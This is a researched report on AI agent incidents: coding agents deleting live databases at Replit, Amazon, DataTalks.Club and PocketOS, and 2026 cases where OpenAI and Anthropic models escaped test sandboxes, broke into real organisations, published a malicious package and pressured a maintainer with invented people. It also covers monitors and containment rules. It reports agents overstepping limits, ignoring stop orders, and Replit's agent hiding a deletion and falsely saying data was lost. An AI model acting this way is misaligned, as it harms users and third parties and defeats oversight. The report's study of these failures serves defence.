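Human review costs much less if software can select the requests that need it. If a filter narrowed the 720 requests to ten that included all the harmful ones, and a person reviewed those ten with the testers' early catch rate of 17%, review would save money if a harmful action costs more than about $800. No real filter will be that accurate, but 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already want agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who inspected the exact changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, so the prompt should show what the action would change.

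## Agents that damaged live systems, and what was changed afterwards

The incident-driven approach assumes that companies can survive their agents' accidents and learn from them. In four cases, the people involved have given enough detail to check this assumption. In each case, a coding agent deleted part of a live system, and no attacker was involved.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent builds it. According to SaaStr's account, he repeatedly told the agent to stop changing the code, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

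The agent could do this because Replit used a single database for development and the live app. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore change real data too. Lemkin had not realised that development and the live app shared a database.

SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion and then claimed that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. He later said that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the deletion, but would have led him to challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone.

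Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would give each app separate development and live databases and keep the agent out of the live one by default. It also announced better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. In a post quoted by The Stack, chief executive Amjad Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in beta but would reach all users automatically within weeks. Users with an older type of development database still have to turn on a setting when they publish, according to Replit's current documentation.

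Separate databases for test and live data would have prevented this loss. Developers commonly keep the two apart, so Replit could have foreseen the problem, but a customer who didn't know the database was shared could not. The separation ordinarily adds little work, though some developers have to move database functions and triggers themselves, because publishing an app carries over only the changes to its tables. Users still cannot enforce a freeze on code changes, which was SaaStr's other complaint.

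### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers what they spend on cloud services. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

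Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in this case didn't need that approval.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also denied that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere within Amazon. In the rebuttal, Amazon didn't dispute that the disruption lasted 13 hours or that Kiro decided to delete the environment.

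The two accounts largely agree on the permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and an overly broad role is dangerous whoever uses it. The accounts differ on whether giving that role to an agent adds to the danger. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. An engineer using the same role without an agent might have tried a smaller repair first, though nobody can check that now.

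AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. Either a narrower role or a second person's approval would probably have prevented the outage, which a senior employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". Peer review slows work more than a narrower role does, because it can also delay harmless changes and urgent repairs. AWS could have caught this mistake with less disruption by requiring a second approval only for deleting live resources.

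### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which has taught courses to over 100,000 people. On 26 February he was using Claude Code to put a second website on AWS, where it would share the course platform's servers and network. Claude had advised against sharing them, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev thought separate set-ups weren't worth the hassle or cost. Sharing would save $5 to $10 a month, according to BestHub's summary of his own account.

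Claude Code made the changes through Terraform, a program that can create or destroy servers, networks and databases. Terraform records what it manages in a file, which was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without that file, Terraform began to create duplicates of things that already existed. When the agent tried to clean up the duplicates, it destroyed the live system instead (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the agent deleted the database, its automatic snapshots and 2.5 years of data.

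The agent had permission to destroy both the live system and the snapshots. Grigorev had also skipped the usual review of Terraform's plan, which lists what a command will create and delete. According to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discovered the loss when he asked Claude where his database was and Claude replied that it was gone. AWS later restored a snapshot.

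Separate infrastructure would have protected the courses for $60 to $120 a year. Reading the Terraform plan would probably have protected them too. It would have taken perhaps a few minutes per change, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was well qualified to do it. The loss was foreseeable, because the agent had advised against the shared set-up. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and he has since added guardrails. He also pays 10% more for AWS, according to the title of his written account of the incident.

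### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

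The agent used a Railway token, although *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says it was an AWS key. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Crane, says the agent found the Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also describes a Railway token stored on the user's machine, and adds that it gave access to everything in the account. Crane's and Railway's accounts both reproduce the same command, which sends the token to Railway's address.

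Crane and Railway disagree about why this token was so powerful. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it allows everything, and that he wasn't warned. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. Railway's project tokens are limited to one project, and optionally to one environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on which operations they allow, so a token for managing the live site's domains could perhaps still have deleted the live database.

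PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands, and Cursor advertised guardrails against them. Neither stopped this deletion, possibly because the agent carried it out with an ordinary web request.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, he restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had restored the data from its off-site disaster backups. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane.

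Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. It now applies the same delay to software requests and to backups. It also promised to review how customers choose a token.

Railway could have foreseen the PocketOS accident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the accident. An employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website. Crane had less chance of foreseeing the accident, because he thought the token could only be used to manage domains. A deployer who tries to grant the minimum can still grant far too much if the provider doesn't make clear what a credential allows.

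Crane could still have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. If his team added one domain a week and spent two minutes fetching the token from a password manager, this would take less than two hours a year. Railway's delay is even less of a burden, since the request still succeeds and nobody has to wait. Crane wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message. That would stop a deletion before it caused an outage, but approval fatigue could make it less effective. With a delay, somebody only has to notice the deletion within 48 hours.

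### Did the four conditions hold?

An incident-driven policy works only if losses are bounded, someone notices failures soon, the team can trace the cause and the fix is applied. The four companies compare as follows:

| Incident | Loss | Notice | Cause | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Lemkin recovered the data | The agent admitted the deletion when he questioned it | One database for testing and live use | Replit separated the databases for its users |
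| Kiro | 13-hour outage of one service in one region | An outage is hard for the operators to miss | A role that was too broad, with no second approval | AWS required peer review |
| DataTalks.Club | AWS restored a snapshot | Grigorev asked the agent about the database | Access to destroy the live system, with no review of the plan | Grigorev added guardrails |
| PocketOS | About two days of disruption, then Railway restored the data | Within ten minutes | An account-wide token in a readable file | Railway delayed deletions for all customers |

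Three of the four owners did not know at the time whether they could get their data back, which weakens what otherwise looks like a good record of learning from failure. Lemkin's agent told him that he couldn't, Grigorev needed help from AWS, and Crane didn't learn about Railway's disaster backups until the weekend. If a policy relies on losses being limited, someone needs to establish that limit beforehand by testing a backup that the agent can't reach.

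Railway recovered the data for Crane, whose post drew more than 6.8 million views, but it may not do the same for the next customer. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same kind of recovery after accidentally deleting data with a database command. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own interface. The new delay on deleting volumes doesn't cover database commands either, so an agent with a database password can still empty the tables, and the delay won't make that data recoverable.

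The causes were fairly easy to trace without relying on the agents' explanations. Crane published what he called a confession, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. An explanation that a model writes afterwards may not reflect what led to the action. Lemkin's agent was wrong even about whether the data still existed. The command Crane published is much better evidence, because it shows which operation the agent requested and from which provider.

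The fixes are the strongest argument for the incident-driven side. Replit and Railway acted within days, and their changes also protect customers whom the accidents didn't affect. But in all four cases, the accident mainly prompted people to apply a precaution they could have taken earlier with about the same effort. Separate test databases were already common, and Railway had already built the 48-hour delay for its website. AWS normally required a second approval, and Claude had warned Grigorev about sharing infrastructure.

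### Whether the lessons reached other companies

Similar deletions have continued. PocketOS lost its database nine months after Replit began separating test data from live data. Crane's post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug behind that accident, but PocketOS still lost its database later.

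More cases followed:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, blames unlimited permissions.
- In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, but it misread a Windows link between folders and deleted the real files, as Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, explains.
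- On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

A fourth case is disputed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent deleted the finished season of a reality show weeks before its premiere. The production company had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" (also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*) and said no AI agent had "acted independently". The dispute makes the case weak evidence about agents, but it does show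 what happens without a working backup, since the company has to edit the whole season again from the raw footage.

Lessons may not even spread well within one company. Nolan reports that Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Internal documents seen by two news organisations had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Even on Amazon's account, a mistake did more damage than the access controls should have allowed, as happened with Kiro.

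Some companies may have learned from the earlier accidents even though similar ones kept happening. A company that read about Replit and separated its databases in time would not have made the news, and far more people were using agents by late 2026, which left more chances for accidents. The lessons seem to spread best when a provider builds them into its product. Railway's customers got the delay without doing anything, but several were still asking for tokens with narrower permissions in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started after the PocketOS accident.

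### What collections of incidents can show

The largest relevant collection of incident reports comes from Cyera, which sells data-security products. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the reports, checked the results by hand, and kept 344 that mattered to businesses. They concluded that in 188 of these, an AI system had caused harm without an attacker being involved.

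Deleting data or code was the most common kind of damage in the collection, with 65 cases, followed by 30 disruptions of a service. Another 23 cases involved hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results. In almost all the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or repository and ran destructive commands without a confirmation step. A deployer could reasonably use the collection to decide which actions to restrict first.

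The numbers are approximate. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 instead of 188, perhaps because some cases fall into more than one category. The number of deletions is 65 in the text but 69 in the chart, and the number of financial losses is 19 in the text but 10 in the chart. Some cases have little to do with an agent's actions. Halamish and Tokarev include the retailer Sears's exposure of 3.7 million customer records, but they describe a publicly accessible database behind its chatbot, which sounds more like a person's configuration error.

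They also write that the damage is usually irreversible, but their report opens with PocketOS and doesn't mention that Railway had restored the data a month earlier. Public databases can also leave out recoveries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss". The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost his data, while the AI Incident Database notes that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot. That entry rests on only two reports. Early news coverage tends to describe the loss, and databases may never add the recovery to their summaries.

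Nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the accident rate per run is unknown. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents having more freedom to act unattended. But more people were also using agents. If reported accidents rose tenfold while the number of runs rose twentyfold, the rate of reported accidents per run would have halved.

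The same gap makes it hard to tell how well a restriction works. Suppose 95% of deletions happened in sessions without a confirmation step. Those sessions are 19 times as likely to end in a deletion as sessions with one if half of all sessions lack the step, but no more likely if 95% of all sessions lack it. Halamish and Tokarev say their recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they judged this in hindsight, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

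Collections of incidents also depend on someone making them public. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, while Amazon's outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sample favours dramatic cases and probably undercounts failures that leave no trace. The real number of incidents is likely far higher than a few hundred. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 47% of respondents said they had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Such surveys have their own bias, though. A security company, Token Security, commissioned another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which also reports that agent incidents are common.

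The survey with the 47% figure also found that companies took hours or days to detect and respond to incidents. Crane took less than ten minutes, but a missing database is among the easiest failures to notice.

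## How OpenAI and Anthropic tightened access after their own agents' incidents in 2026

Companies that build agents have had incidents too, and they noticed some of them only months later. Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network and find hidden data called a flag. To measure a model's full capabilities, testers switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. Testers had told these agents to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an ordinary coding agent would behave, but better evidence of how well restrictions hold against a capable agent that is trying hard.

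### What the companies disclosed over the summer

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and that agents meant to work alone shared their discoveries. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

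The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps AI developers run security tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it open.

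- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Four of the six runs were attacks on this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
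- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case at Irregular on 4 August. One of its models was also told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and it broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own account the same day. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer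 into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Open on purpose, open by mistake, and broken through

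AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same permission became more dangerous because newer agents could do more with it.

A restriction-first tester would have asked what the agents needed the internet for. Downloading tools requires reading from certain sites, but not posting on them or creating accounts. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because the most serious attempt took place on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools an agent might want. AISI would also have had to limit what agents could do on GitHub.

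At Irregular, the policy was already nominally restriction-first, since everyone intended the tests to run without internet access. The open connection interrupted nobody's work, which made it the kind of mistaken grant that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. The prompts made things worse by giving the agents a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise, so an unverified restriction may have been more dangerous here than openly acknowledged access.

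OpenAI's incident is the hardest case for restriction-first permissions. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and allowed network access only for installing software packages, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. A sandbox makes escape less likely but does not rule it out when an agent can find new flaws.

The sandbox still helped, because the agents had to spend a lot of computation getting out and left signs of their activity for weeks. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

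Tasks that agents couldn't complete, or thought they couldn't, played a part in all three cases:

- Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face incident.
- At Irregular, agents looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets.
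- In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Restriction can therefore cause problems beyond delay and lost work, because a persistent agent may try to get around a limit that makes its task impossible. A deployer who withholds access should give the agent an acceptable way to stop and report that it can't finish. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report in such cases.

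The incidents also show that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, so a team that watched 600 such runs would have had roughly a 97% chance of seeing no problems. In the UK test, by contrast, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The larger set covers many different tests and models, so neither figure is a general failure rate, and a record from one setting can be poor evidence about another.

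### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The delay between an event and its discovery ranged from at most three days to about seven months:

| Event | When it began | When the people running the agent discovered it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion by the early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other intrusions | April | 24 July | About three months |
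| OpenAI agents' first unintended internet access | 26 May | One team saw signs in late May; a security alert led to a full investigation on 19 July | 54 days until the alert |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Actions in the UK test | 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | September | About two months |

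Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, submitted the police tip to a website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had the evidence of its intrusions all along. It began its review on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day, so the long delay happened because nobody had looked. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reads a random tenth of its transcripts has only a 47% chance of reading at least one of six bad runs. The January case also shows that a search can only cover the runs that someone knows to include.

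The organisations that the agents broke into did not reliably detect the intrusions either. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had noticed before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's own account supports this for the two it had reached by 30 July; it was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face, however, detected and stopped the activity on its systems. It disclosed the activity on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The software registry's security systems also removed Mythos 5's package automatically.

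AISI was much faster, even though it hadn't built monitoring for this particular test. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI told OpenAI about its model's two actions on 3 August, six days later.

OpenAI's response to an outage in July shows why teams need to trace a failure's cause as well as notice the failure. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. The leaders of the response hadn't understood the significance of what another team had seen in May, so they fixed the outage without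 containing the agents.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude had repeatedly said it was in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. A company that accepted the first explanation might have fixed the network connection without addressing the model's behaviour.

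### Anthropic's hardening from April

Anthropic had started restricting access before any of these disclosures. Its security team began a company-wide effort in early April, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because employees were using autonomous agents on a scale its access controls weren't built for.

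Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding customer data or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity. It also retired some older shared services.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to security and safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't report the total effort, but if the 150 engineers averaged two months each, they spent 25 engineer-years on this work.

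This is a good example of a company tightening access because of a forecast rather than waiting for an accident, although the January intrusion had already happened and at least one more happened in April. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July 30 incidents, which took place in Irregular's environment. Blocking outbound traffic from Anthropic's own clusters could not close a connection in that environment.

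Anthropic acknowledges that the work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The agent could do damage outside the test without holding any sensitive access, but a company might easily overlook that risk because a test full of invented companies seems to contain nothing worth protecting. A restriction-first deployer therefore needs a list of every place its agents run, including contractors' systems.

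### What changed for tests

By 31 August, Anthropic had asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows the same practices internally:

- Tests run without internet access by default, inside a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.
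- Testers verify the configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report any it can exploit, and confirm that the challenge has a solution.
- A monitor watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. If the agent leaves its scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic's own classifier also blocks attempts to escape before they take effect.
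- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. These must be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

A configuration check would have stopped the intrusions at Irregular most directly. Blocking internet access by default would have prevented the actions in the UK test, though AISI would then have had to supply the tools another way. Neither measure would have stopped OpenAI's agents, whose sandbox already had no direct internet access. Stopping them depended on stronger isolation and real-time blocking.

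Explicit scope is probably the weakest of the four. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt already identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off-limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on until there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

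Newer models behave better but still need containment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models showed this willingness only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The new real-time monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic was making the default for more customers in the same months, would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations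 from auto mode's classifier.

OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read models' reasoning. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. When OpenAI retrospectively tested these monitors on the Hugging Face incident, they were very effective, but some agents in that incident had written openly that their actions might be unauthorised. The monitors may do worse when a model has wrongly concluded that its actions are acceptable.

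Another of OpenAI's new rules applies fail-safe defaults to incident response. When one of the most severe alerts pages the responders, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI restarted its tests before anyone understood the problem. The company is also building more isolated sandboxes, and network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service isn't enough to open a path to the internet.

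AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding detailed network controls and real-time monitoring to its cyber tests. Anthropic wrote on 23 October that open internet access was no longer standard in those tests.

### More incidents in September and October

The changes made over the summer mainly covered cybersecurity tests and training, but the next incidents to be disclosed involved agents searching ordinary websites. On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government sites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models.

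In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

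On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

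Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In August, it had made no internet access the default for cybersecurity tests, and the October suspension extended that restriction to other kinds of test. Each rule was restriction-first, but Anthropic applied it to a new area only after an incident there. Some of the October cases came from Claude's use in Anthropic's ordinary work, which a limit on evaluations doesn't cover.

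### What the pauses cost and what has resumed

Both companies stopped a good deal of work while they tightened access. Their announcements give this picture:

| Work | Paused | Last reported status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | From 23 July, briefly | Running again by 31 August |
| External cyber evaluations of Anthropic's pre-release models | After the July incidents | Resumed under the new practices by 31 August |
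| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August; some high-risk environments were still paused |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | From 9 October | Suspended |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Some research work was slowly resuming by 26 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Already on hold in mid-August | Still on hold on 26 August |
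| Training of OpenAI's latest models | From 25 September | No date given for resuming |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's first training pause on 18 August, and Nolan (2026) reported one at Anthropic two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping development altogether.

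Neither company gave a figure for the cost of the lost work. OpenAI wrote in July that its strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August that the response had caused significant costs and delays. The incident was only one reason for OpenAI's August pause. Early evidence also suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Some of the delay would therefore probably have happened without the incident.

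It is unclear how much of the remaining work had resumed by early December. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Both companies released new models in the autumn, including Astra, but these releases don't show whether the September pause has ended or the largest run has begun, because a company can release a model it trained mostly before a pause.

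Preventing the intrusions at Irregular would have taken very little effort by comparison. If an automatic check of the network connection took ten seconds, running it before all 141,006 test runs would have used about 390 hours of computer time and almost no human attention. The agent worked for at least ten hours in each of the runs that led to Anthropic's intrusions, so the check would have lengthened them by less than 0.03%. OpenAI had no equally easy way to prevent the escape from its sandbox, because a simple connection check would have found the sandbox closed.
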